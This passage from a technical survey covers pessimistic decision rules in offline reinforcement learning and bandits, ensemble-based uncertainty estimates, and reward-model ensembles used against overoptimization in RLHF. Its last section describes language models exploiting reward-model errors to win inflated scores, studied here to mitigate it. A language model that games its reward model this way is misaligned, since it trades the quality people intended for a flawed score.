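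For payoffs with normal noise and a standard deviation of 1, every true average lies above its lower bound with probability at least 1 − δ.

Take two options, FAMILIAR with 1,000 records and RARE with 4. With δ = 0.05, β is about 2.72.

| Option | Records | Average payoff | Margin | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAMILIAR | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.09 | **0.41** | 0.59 |
| RARE | 4 | **0.90** | 1.36 | −0.46 | **2.26** |

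An agent that chooses by the averages takes RARE, and so does an optimistic agent that chooses by the upper bounds. The pessimistic agent takes FAMILIAR. It would choose RARE only if RARE had at least 32 records with the same average.

An agent that shrinks its estimates toward a prior mean of 0.3 takes FAMILIAR if s is below about 0.35 and RARE if s is above that. The main attraction of the lower-bound rule is that it needs no prior, but its scores are too low by design instead of right on average.

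*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives a more extreme example. There are 1,000 options that pay either 0 or 1. The first pays 1 with probability 0.99 and has 10,000 records. The others pay 1 with probability 0.01 and have one record each. At least one of the 999 bad options almost certainly paid 1 on its only trial, which gives it a perfect average, while the good option's average is almost certainly below 1. An agent that picks the highest average therefore nearly always picks a bad option, while an agent that uses lower bounds nearly always picks the good one.

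The margin helps only because it differs between options. Buckman and colleagues point out that subtracting the same large constant from every estimate would be just as pessimistic but would not change which option is chosen.

### Why coverage of the best policy is enough

The lower-bound rule has a simple guarantee. Write b(a) for the margin of option a, and suppose every true average μ(a) is within b(a) of its estimate. Then

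μ(best) − μ(chosen) ≤ μ(best) − [μ̂(chosen) − b(chosen)]
≤ μ(best) − [μ̂(best) − b(best)]
≤ 2b(best)

The first step holds because the chosen option is worth at least its lower bound. The second holds because the agent chose the option with the highest lower bound, and the third because the best option's estimate is at most b(best) too low. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give this proof in a footnote to *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and say they believe the result was already folklore.

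So if FAMILIAR is the better option, the agent loses at most 0.17, however little it knows about RARE. If RARE is better, the bound is 2.72, which is too large to be useful. The same argument works when the agent is compared with any option, not just the best one, so whatever RARE is worth, the agent does at most 0.17 worse than if it had chosen FAMILIAR.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the guarantee to tasks with H steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. For each state s and action a at step h, it computes

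Q̂ₕ(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γₕ(s, a)

The margin Γₕ has to be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, no estimate is off by more than its margin. The algorithm then picks the action with the highest score in each state. Its loss, compared with the best policy π*, is at most

2 Σₕ E[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)], averaged over the states and actions that π* would visit

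The margins for all other states and actions do not affect the bound. When there are few states and each action always has the same effect in a given state, Γₕ is β/√(N + 1), where N is how often that state and action appear in the dataset at that step. If the best route has three steps and each appears 99 times, the bound is 0.6β. If one of the three appears only 3 times, the bound rises to 1.4β. Adding a million records of other routes would barely change the bound, because β grows very slowly with the size of the dataset.

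Jin and colleagues also explain what goes wrong without the margin. They split the loss into three parts. One is zero or negative for an agent that always takes its highest-scoring action. Another is the error along the best policy's path, which no method can avoid. The third, which they call spurious correlation, is the optimizer's curse spread over many steps. Because the policy is learned from the same data that produced the errors, it leads to states where the errors happen to be favourable. Subtracting a valid margin removes this third part.

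Jin and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For any algorithm, there is a problem on which its loss is at least a fixed fraction of the same sum without the factor β. They assume little about the data, only that the records come from the environment in which the policy will act. The margins are harder to obtain. They calculate them for problems with a simple linear structure, but nobody can count visits this way in a large neural network, so practical systems often use disagreement within an ensemble instead.

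The idea has since become standard. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a review, concludes that an agent maximising lower bounds loses payoff only by underestimating the best policy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same penalty to Q-learning, which learns the values of actions without building a model of the environment. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) extends the guarantee to agents that are also risk-averse. Its method estimates the whole distribution of payoffs under each policy, scores that distribution with a risk measure, and subtracts a margin for estimation error. The loss again depends only on how well the data determine the distribution of payoffs under the best policy.

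### Two kinds of pessimistic algorithm

Buckman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a more general inequality. Let f(x) be the true value of an option and f̂(x) its estimate. If x* is the best option and the agent picks the one with the highest estimate, its loss is at most

minₓ { [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + maxₓ { f̂(x) − f(x) }

The first term is small if there is at least one good option that the agent doesn't badly underestimate. The second term is the largest overestimate of any option, so one large overestimate can make the guarantee useless. Underestimates are much less dangerous, and a pessimistic rule produces more of them to reduce overestimates.

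Pessimistic algorithms can be divided into two families. Uncertainty-aware algorithms subtract more from a value estimate when there is less data for that state and action. Proximal algorithms penalise a policy for departing from the behaviour in the dataset. Suppose a dataset has 900,000 records of one option and 100,000 of another that is clearly better. An uncertainty-aware algorithm switches to the better option because it subtracts very little from either estimate. A proximal algorithm still penalises the switch because the people who produced the data chose that option only a tenth of the time.

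Buckman and colleagues show that the proximal penalty is an uncertainty penalty that assumes the largest possible error everywhere. A proximal algorithm may therefore never find the best policy, even with unlimited data. The researchers still considered such algorithms the only theoretically justified choice for neural networks at the time, because they knew of no sound way to measure a network's uncertainty.

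They tested both families in a grid of 8 by 8 squares, where each move had a 20% chance of going in a random direction, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. One experiment used 2,000 recorded moves and varied the policy that produced them from random to optimal. Another varied the number of moves from 1 to 200,000, using data from a policy that acted randomly half the time and optimally otherwise. An algorithm with no penalty did badly when the data came from a mostly predictable policy, because many actions were missing from the records. The uncertainty-aware algorithm did better than the proximal one, which roughly tracked the results of plain imitation but improved on them.

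They also ran proximal algorithms on four simplified Atari games, with 500,000 recorded moves per dataset. The pessimistic algorithm did well both on near-optimal data, where the unpenalised algorithm did badly, and on more random data, where imitation did badly. On Freeway, however, the pessimistic algorithm barely improved on imitation, while the unpenalised one was close to optimal on data of intermediate randomness. These results are less reliable than the grid results because each is an average of only three runs and scores varied widely during training. Since proximal algorithms are the weaker family, the results also don't show how much a good measure of uncertainty would have helped.

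### When optimism does just as well

Xiao and colleagues challenge the view that pessimism is the uniquely right way to use a fixed dataset. They study every rule that picks the option with the highest value of

μ̂(a) + c/√n(a), with c anywhere from −β to β

The lower-bound rule has c = −β, picking the highest average has c = 0, and the optimistic rule has c = β. All of these rules have been proved minimax-optimal up to a logarithmic factor, so no other rule has a much smaller worst-case loss. The worst case always depends on the option with the fewest records. A pessimistic agent does badly if that option is excellent, and an optimistic agent does badly if it is terrible. In both cases, the loss can be on the order of 1/√n for that option.

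The rules differ a great deal on particular problems. The pessimistic rule does well if at least one good option has plenty of records. For the optimistic rule to do well, every option worse than some good one needs plenty of records, so that the agent can rule them all out. That is usually a harder condition to meet. Suppose m of the k options, chosen at random, have unlimited records and the rest have one each. The pessimistic rule then has the smaller upper bound on its loss with probability at least

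1 − m!(k − m)!/k!

This is one half for two options, but over 99% for ten options when five are well covered. A smaller upper bound doesn't always mean a smaller loss, but simulations that compared actual losses showed a similar pattern. With two options, the pessimistic and optimistic rules each had the smaller loss half the time, and the pessimistic rule did better more often as the number of options grew.

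No rule can be close to the best on every problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for any rule, there is a problem on which some other minimax-optimal rule does better by an arbitrarily large factor.

The pessimistic rule does best under a criterion that divides the loss by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value, even for someone who already knows which option is best. If FAMILIAR is best, the typical error in estimating its value is about 0.03, so an agent that picks RARE and loses 0.3 does very badly. If RARE is best, the typical error is about 0.5, so an agent that misses it is penalized little. Under this criterion, the pessimistic rule is within a factor of about √log n of the best possible, where n is the total number of records. For the other two rules, the ratio of loss to difficulty can grow without limit, even after allowing for that factor.

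This also reconciles the results of Xiao and colleagues with those of Jin and colleagues, whose lower bound is likewise on the loss relative to uncertainty about the best policy. But this criterion gives less weight to the mistakes that pessimistic agents make. That seems reasonable when the records come from competent people, who will have used good options often, but it is harder to defend when the records come from people who neglected the best option.

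A different criterion can favour yet another rule. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) argues that lower bounds are "inherently flawed" if the aim is to limit regret as judged by the agent's posterior, and proposes minimising a bound on that regret directly. If the agent trusts its prior and wants the highest average payoff from a single choice, no rule beats picking the highest shrunk estimate.

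### When the agent can still learn after deployment

The case for pessimism is also weaker if the agent will keep learning after it starts to act. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies an agent that starts with a fixed dataset and then makes more choices. With one choice left, choosing RARE means risking that choice on the evidence of four records. With 10,000 choices left, trying RARE 50 times would reduce the total payoff by only about 10 if its true average were 0.3, but could raise it by nearly 4,000 if the average were 0.9.

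Sentenac and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that starts close to the lower-bound rule and moves towards the optimistic rule as the number of rounds grows. They prove that, at any point, it does nearly as well as the better of the two. They measure its loss against the policy that produced the data as well as against the best option, because an organisation replacing its current policy will want to know that the new one isn't worse. The optimistic rule can do much worse than the existing policy at first, because if all but one of the options have plenty of records, it starts with the unknown one, however good the others are.

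*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) drops the penalty altogether. Its agent maximises its average return over a posterior of models, and its policy can depend on everything it has seen since it began to act. In one example, the agent chooses between two options, and all the data come from one that gives a reward of 1 half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent sticks to that option for all 100 rounds. Without a penalty, it tries the unknown option for a few rounds and then settles on the better one. It does slightly worse than the cautious agent if the unknown option is bad, and much better if it is good.

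On 33 standard datasets, their full algorithm performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and set new records on 7. On the realistic tasks, it was strongest when the data quality was low, as the two-option example would suggest. This is good evidence that a penalty isn't always necessary. However, the algorithm still uses uncertainty as a safeguard by cutting simulated runs short when its models' predictions differ too much. It also relies on the agent surviving its early mistakes, which is fine in a simulated benchmark but may not be in a hospital. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) also rejects the penalty, on the grounds that pessimism may stop a policy from coping with situations outside its data.

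If an agent uses a penalty, someone has to choose its size. Cetin and Celiktutan (2023), in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far agents overestimated or underestimated their future rewards while they were still gathering data. The error differed between tasks, between stages of training, and even between runs that differed only in their random seed, so no fixed penalty could be right throughout. Their method makes the penalty a multiple of the disagreement between several value estimates, and adjusts the multiple during training to keep the average error near zero, an aim closer to shrinkage than to a lower bound. On a simulated walking task, the agent reached a score of 5,000 in under 100,000 steps, more than nine times faster than the standard algorithm it was built on.

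## How an ensemble of models stands in for uncertainty

A neural network usually has to score inputs that aren't in its training data, so an agent that relies on one can't set its margins by counting records. The common workaround is to train an ensemble of networks and treat their disagreement about an input as epistemic uncertainty.

A small example shows why this can work. Suppose the data are two points, y = 0 at x = 0 and y = 1 at x = 1, and each member of the ensemble is a curve of the form

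y = x + c · x(x − 1)

where c depends on how training happened to start. Every such curve passes through both points. Members with c = −1, 0 and 1 predict 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at x = 0.5, but −3, 3 and 9 at x = 3. Training makes the members agree where there are data and leaves them free to differ elsewhere. But if all three had started with c = 1, they would all predict 9 at x = 3, whatever the truth. Disagreement is a good guide to ignorance only if the members differ from each other in roughly the ways they might differ from the truth.

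*A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists the usual ways to make the networks in an ensemble differ: random starting weights, a different order of training data, resampled data, and random alterations to the data. The method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) needs only the first two, and it trains every network on the full dataset. Resampling made the results worse, probably because a sample drawn with replacement contains on average only 63% of the distinct data points.

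Networks that all train on the same data can't show how a different dataset would have changed their predictions. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes a way to measure this effect separately. The method trains B networks on the full dataset, then another B on each of B resampled versions. Differences between networks trained on the same version come from randomness in training, and differences between versions come from the data. With B = 10 this takes 110 networks, which helps explain why most people vary only the random start.

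An agent can use the ensemble members' predictions in any of the pessimistic rules. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020), for instance, an ensemble learns in many simulated environments how actions change the world. In a new environment, the agent scores each plan by the worst half of the outcomes the ensemble predicts. The range of predictions narrows as data arrive, so the agent becomes less cautious.

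### When an ensemble resembles a posterior

An ensemble gives each of its k members a weight of 1/k, as though they were random draws from the posterior. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) explains that, with a suitable training loss, each network is instead a local peak of the posterior, meaning that no small change to the network would make it more probable.

According to *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025), a set of peaks approximates the whole posterior well when the peaks are sharp and equally high. The approximation gets worse if several ensemble members end up at the same peak, or if peaks with very different probabilities get the same weight. The ensemble also leaves out the plausible models around each peak.

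Adding members doesn't fix this. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) notes that deep ensembles don't converge to the true posterior even as the number of members grows without limit. In practice they still tend to beat methods designed to approximate the posterior, and ensemble methods with proofs of convergence have done no better than ordinary deep ensembles. Because the standard losses are convex, the averaged prediction's loss is also guaranteed to be no higher than the members' average loss. This is a good reason to average the predictions, but it doesn't show that the members' disagreement measures uncertainty.

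Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, argues that ensembles are Bayesian because they average exactly over a posterior. The prior comes from the data and puts all its probability on a few single points. This justifies calling ensembles Bayesian but does less to address the practical worry, since such a prior gives no probability to any model outside the ensemble.

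A small ensemble can miss the worst plausible model even if its members are perfect draws from the posterior. In the running example, the model in which NOVEL's payoff is −10 has a probability of 1/5. Five independent draws miss it with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Every member then values NOVEL at 8 or 9, and an agent using the worst-member rule takes it. The agent would need 14 draws to bring the chance of a miss below 5%. If the bad model had a probability of 1 in 100, five draws would miss it 95% of the time.

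### The worst-member rule as a hidden margin

What the worst-member rule does on average is subtract a margin. Take two members whose values a and b have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The lower value is

min(a, b) = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2

The difference a − b has a standard deviation of √2 · σ, and its absolute value averages 2σ/√π. The expected minimum lies half that distance below the mean, or σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ.

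The margin grows with the number of members. Suppose the option HUNCH has a mean value of 5, and each member's estimate of it has an independent normal error with σ = 1. Every member values the alternative, COIN, at 4.

| Members | Expected minimum below the mean | Average score of HUNCH | Better average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 4.44 | HUNCH |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 4.15 | HUNCH |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 3.84 | COIN |
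| 10 | 1.54σ | 3.46 | COIN |
| 30 | 2.04σ | 2.96 | COIN |

The margins come from a University of Washington table, except the three-member margin, which comes from the CBU statistics Wiki's *Quick formula for the expected value of a Normal order statistic*. The margins are the same size as the overestimates in the optimizer's curse, but with the opposite sign.

Enlarging the ensemble from three members to five changes the agent's usual choice from HUNCH to COIN, although its evidence about HUNCH is the same. With normal errors, the margin grows without limit as members are added. This is odd for a measure of caution, because a developer who can afford more computers gets a more timid agent.

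An, Moon and colleagues (2021) used this property in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*. They started with a standard algorithm that trains two value networks, each of which predicts the total future reward from taking an action in a state, and uses the lower prediction. Then they just added more networks. The gap between the mean and minimum predictions was much larger for random actions than for actions like those in the dataset, and adding networks increased that difference.

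The two-network version averaged 16.2 across 18 simulated walking and running tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Tuning the number of networks for each task raised the average to 84.5, compared with 73.7 for CQL, a leading pessimistic method. Some datasets needed five networks or fewer, but those for a one-legged hopping robot needed 200 to 500. An and colleagues use an approximation that puts the minimum of 500 estimates about three standard deviations below the mean.

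An and colleagues traced the need for so many networks to a lack of variety among them. Close to the data, the networks' predictions often rose and fell together as the action changed, so in some directions the predictions agreed even for actions missing from the data. They added a term to the training loss that penalises this similarity. This version needed fewer than 50 networks for the hopping robot and averaged 85.2. On a dataset of only 5,000 recorded moves, in which a robotic hand turns a pen, it scored 52.1, compared with 9.5 for the plain ensemble.

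In these experiments, then, the number of networks largely determined how cautious the agent was. A designer who wants a margin of 3σ could set it directly by taking the mean minus three standard deviations. With that rule, adding networks would make the estimate of σ more accurate without making the agent more cautious.

### Estimating the spread from a few members

That estimate is poor when the ensemble is small. For normally distributed values, Hahami and colleagues give the relative error of the estimated variance as

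√(2/(k − 1))

A variance estimated from five ensemble members is typically off by about 71%, so if an option's true variance is 4, the estimate is typically off by about 2.8. The typical error is 100% with three members and 47% with ten, and reducing it to 10% takes 201 members.

These errors bias the choice when an agent compares many options. An option's score is inflated if its estimated mean is too high or its estimated spread is too low, so the agent tends to pick options whose uncertainty it has underestimated. The optimizer's curse therefore affects the margin subtracted for uncertainty as well as the estimate of the mean.

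Small ensembles also bias the entropic risk measure. Hahami and colleagues point out that applying the formula to a finite sample gives a value that is too high on average. In the running example, the true value of NOVEL at τ = 1 is −8.39, but the average over ensembles of five random draws is only about −3.0, because a third of those ensembles miss the −10 model and value NOVEL at more than 8. For small ensembles, they recommend the variance penalty, since a handful of values gives very little information about the shape of the tails.

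Clements and colleagues use only two networks. Each predicts many points of the distribution of returns, 50 in their illustration. Half the squared difference between the networks' predictions, averaged over those points, is an unbiased estimate of the epistemic variance. On a toy dataset, the estimate was small near the data and large far from it. But averaging makes the estimate precise only if the errors at different points are uncorrelated, which seems doubtful when the same network predicts all 50. An estimate that is right on average may therefore still be far off for a particular input.

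### Shared and independent training targets

In tasks with many steps, a designer also has to decide when to subtract the margin. A value network learns by moving its prediction towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the predicted value of the next state. The discount γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. Since each target contains a prediction, errors feed into later training. An ensemble can handle this in two ways:

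- Independent targets: each network uses its own prediction for the next state, and the agent subtracts a margin only when it scores an action.
- Shared pessimistic targets: all the networks train towards the same target, which already uses the ensemble's minimum, or its mean minus a margin, for the next state.

Shared targets are more common, and An and colleagues use them. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that shared targets can produce higher values than an agent would get with no pessimism.

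Their proof is for infinitely wide networks that differ only in their random starts, with a margin of one standard deviation. A matrix C describes how a change in the target for one record alters the prediction for the next state of another. Let S = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …, which adds up these effects over repeated rounds of training, and let d be a member's random deviation at each next state before they spread. Once training has settled, the amount subtracted from each value is

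independent targets: √E[(S d)²]
shared targets: S √E[d²]

The penalty with independent targets is a square root, so it can't be negative. With shared targets, S multiplies the penalty after the square root is taken. Some entries of S can be negative, because raising a network's prediction in one place can lower it in another. These entries can make the penalty negative, which turns it into a bonus.

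In an example with two records, A and B, and γ = 0.5, the networks' predictions have a spread of 1 at the state after A and 4 at the state after B. Raising B's target by 1 lowers the prediction at the state after A by 0.8, and there are no other effects. With shared targets, the margin of 4 lowers B's target by 2, which raises the prediction at the state after A by 1.6. Subtracting that state's own margin of 1 leaves its value 0.6 higher than it would be without pessimism. With independent targets, each member's deviation at the state after A is its own error there minus 0.4 times its error at the state after B. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(1² + 1.6²), or about 1.89, and the agent subtracts all of it.

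Ghasemipour and colleagues checked how easily this happens with simple linear models. They generated states, actions and rewards at random, in datasets of five episodes with five steps each, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. They kept only the runs where γ times the norm of C was below 1, since the values may otherwise grow without limit. In 221 runs, at least 22% of those kept, shared targets gave an optimistic value to at least one state and action. This shows that the problem doesn't depend on infinitely wide networks, but because the simulation was designed to expose the flaw, it doesn't show how common the problem is in realistic tasks.

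The MSG algorithm trains separate networks on independent targets and scores each action by the mean of their estimates minus a multiple of the standard deviation. On standard walking and running tasks, it roughly matched the best existing methods. On a second set of control tasks, it matched or beat the leading methods in nearly every case, with networks about a sixtieth the size. The exception was a task with a running humanoid, which seemed to need the larger networks.

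The biggest gains came in mazes, where a simulated four-legged robot has to get from one corner to the opposite one. The agent learns only from recordings of robots that wandered along arbitrary paths, and the only reward is near the goal. To succeed, it must join pieces of different recordings. The table compares MSG with the published scores of CQL and IQL, another leading method.

| Maze and dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
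|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 74.0 | 87.5 | **98.6** | 97.8 |
| Small, diverse | **84.0** | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | **89.6** |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | **88.6** |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | **72.6** |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | **71.4** |

Ghasemipour and colleagues report MSG's best settings for each maze, which somewhat overstates its performance. But tuning alone is unlikely to explain MSG's leads of 24 and 33 points over IQL on the large mazes. They also tuned CQL and couldn't get it to work in the medium and large mazes.

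To test whether independence was responsible, they changed only the two lines of code that compute the targets. In the mazes, both kinds of shared target failed completely, with both 4 and 64 networks. On the walking and running tasks, shared targets with a standard-deviation margin did worse than a single network. Shared minimum targets matched MSG with 4 networks, but with 64 their performance dropped sharply on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's stayed the same. We would expect this if adding members increases the margin under the worst-member rule but not under the standard-deviation rule.

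The case for independent targets is harder to reconcile with the success of An and colleagues, who used shared minimum targets with up to 500 networks. But they tuned the number of networks for each task and didn't test on the mazes. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe the datasets for the walking and running tasks as close to demonstrations for a learner to copy, so errors in the estimated values may do less harm there. The evidence for independent targets is strong for tasks where an agent has to combine many partial examples, and weaker for other tasks.

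MSG used margins of four or eight standard deviations in the mazes. If the networks' spread accurately measured their error, four should be more than enough. A plausible explanation is that the networks' predictions are much closer to each other than to the truth. Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that the spread was not enough when a dataset contained only expert behaviour. The ensemble then had no examples of bad actions from which to predict their values, and MSG needed an additional penalty on actions outside the data.

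### Cheaper substitutes for separate networks

The costs of training, storing and running an ensemble all grow in proportion to its size, as *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) points out. MSG with 64 networks trained at about a ninth of the speed of a single network. For large language models the expense is much more serious, so researchers have developed cheaper substitutes:

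- Multi-head ensembles share one network and give each member its own final layer.
- Multi-input multi-output (MIMO) networks take several copies of the input and produce one prediction for each member.
- Batch ensembles share the main weights but give each member a small set of adjustments.
- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of a single network, so that repeated predictions differ.
- A Bayesian last layer keeps a posterior over the weights of the final layer only, which gives a mean and variance in one pass.

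Ghasemipour and colleagues tried the first three in place of MSG's separate networks. On the walking and running tasks, all three were competitive, and batch ensembles did best among them. In the mazes, the three failed under most settings, even with 64 members. Multi-head ensembles of 64 ran eight times faster than separate networks, but the speed is of little use if the agent can't solve the maze.

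Sharing weights probably removes some of the variety the method depends on. A Bayesian last layer has a similar weakness, because it treats everything the earlier layers learned as certain. If those layers represent two very different inputs in the same way, uncertainty about the final weights cannot distinguish them.

### Testing whether disagreement predicts error

Disagreement within an ensemble is useful only if it is larger where the ensemble's predictions are more wrong. This is difficult to test when people supply the labels, because a wrong prediction may be due to something the models haven't learned or to randomness in human judgement. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, avoided this problem by building an artificial judge to supply the labels.

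They used pairs of text summaries in which people had chosen the better one. They trained a model on all the comparisons and treated its probabilities as the true ones. They then drew new labels from those probabilities and trained an ensemble on part of the data. Since they knew the exact probability behind each label, they could measure the ensemble's real error on every pair and compare it with the variance of the members' predictions.

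Disagreement was only weakly correlated with error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. Resampling the data for each member made no significant difference. In a separate test on the human labels, choosing the 4,096 training comparisons with the most ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random.

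Even an ideal ensemble wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, since a prediction with a wide spread can still be right by luck. But the failure to beat random selection suggests that the disagreement was uninformative. The result is more worrying because the ensemble's overall probabilities were well calibrated. Predictions made with 70% confidence were right roughly 70% of the time. A developer who checked only calibration could easily conclude that the ensemble's uncertainty was reliable, although an agent averse only to ignorance needs the part of that uncertainty that comes from disagreement.

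Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar, because all started from the same pretrained language model and differed at first only in a random final layer. They contrast this with earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games, where choosing data by disagreement helped in about three quarters of the tasks. Their study covers only one task and models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that ensembles of language models must fail this way.

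More recent work tries to calibrate the uncertainty directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single reward model that predicts a range of quantiles for each output's score. It then applies conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples with known scores to find how many neighbouring quantile bands an interval must span to contain the score in 90% of cases. The method uses that number of bands for new outputs. If new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the intervals contain the true score at least 90% of the time on average, even if the predicted quantiles are poor.

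Pan and colleagues compared this with other methods, testing each on the half of the test cases where it was most confident. The table shows each method's mean squared error on its half for three datasets of rated outputs.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
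| Calibrated intervals | **0.387** | **0.383** | **0.013** |

The deep ensemble did much better here than Gleave and Irving's results would suggest, cutting the error by 29% to 68% compared with a random half. But the two tests measure different things. Pan and colleagues count all error against the recorded score, so a method can do well by avoiding cases where the scores are noisy, even if it doesn't measure the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. Each method also makes its own predictions, so some of the differences may come from better predictions rather than better estimates of which ones are reliable.

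Calibrated intervals have the same problem when used as a source of pessimism. Their width reflects the spread of scores in the data, including spread due to chance, so an agent that subtracts the width will avoid COIN as well as NOVEL. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the held-out ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals may become unreliable when training pushes a language model towards outputs unlike those in the calibration data, and they leave a fuller test to future work.

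## Ensembles of learned reward models and the errors they share

Training pushes a language model towards unusual outputs because its reward model scores some of them too highly. A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair with a label for the answer a person preferred. If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, the model predicts that people will prefer y₂ to y₁ with probability

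1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. An answer that scores 2 points higher than another should win about 88% of comparisons with it.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model itself in many small steps, so that its answers score higher. The quantity it raises is usually

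r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the language model gives answer y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability it gave before this training began. On average, the second term is β times the KL divergence between the new model and the old one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that without this penalty the language model may exploit the reward model's errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the distance that training may move the model as a "KL budget". Best-of-n sampling uses up some of this budget too. Its divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and 8.4 for 12,500.

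Generating more candidate answers for a reward model to choose from improves accuracy at first and then reduces it. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested this on school mathematics problems, which have checkable answers. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and a reward model chose among them. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On a harder set of reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. This is overoptimization, and it resembles the optimizer's curse when some estimates are noisier than others. The reward model is fairly accurate on typical answers and much less accurate on strange ones, so a longer search finds more strange answers whose scores are too high.

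### A large model in place of human judges

Asking people to rate every answer during training would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated the judgements of a large "gold" reward model as the truth and trained smaller reward models on them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used the same design for the first systematic test of whether ensembles help.

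Their gold model had 7 billion parameters. It compared pairs of answers that a language model with 1.4 billion parameters had written to 46,000 prompts. Human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time or more, so Coste and colleagues also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels wrong. On each version they trained five reward models of 44 million parameters, about 160 times smaller than the gold model. The five models had the same training data and differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of the final scoring layer.

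Coste and colleagues then combined the five scores by the mean, the worst-member rule or a variance penalty with λ = 0.5. They ran best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model with correct labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels, though these percentages depend on where the gold score has its zero. The worst-member rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization in either case, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. One member that badly overrates an answer can raise the mean enough for that answer to win, but the worst-member rule ignores the inflated score if any other member scores the answer correctly.

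The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it. Adding a penalty of β = 0.01 stopped it with almost no loss of performance. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which limited the language model to a much smaller improvement. The pessimistic rules kept their advantage when the reward models were nearly as large as the language model, and with both larger and smaller training sets.

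These are good results, but the experiment leaves out an important source of shared error, the habits of human judges. The gold model defines the truth, so its own biases can't be mistakes. If it overrates long answers, long answers count as better in this experiment. Wrong labels scattered through the data don't consistently favour any type of answer either. The five reward models could still share errors that came from their common starting model.

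### Human judgements and separate pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and made their ensemble members differ more deeply by varying pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text before it is trained as a reward model. They pretrained five models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained each model five times as a reward model for each task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually accurate news summaries.

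The 25 models performed similarly on ordinary test data. For Reddit summaries, the largest ones predicted human preferences with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining ranked the same 16 candidate answers, they disagreed on the best one more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining tended to overrate each other's top choices. A developer therefore can't tell from test accuracy which reward models will make the same errors.

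The next table shows how often the chosen summary beat one from the unassisted language model, as judged by a larger reward model. Each ensemble averaged the scores of its five reward models.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | **90%** |

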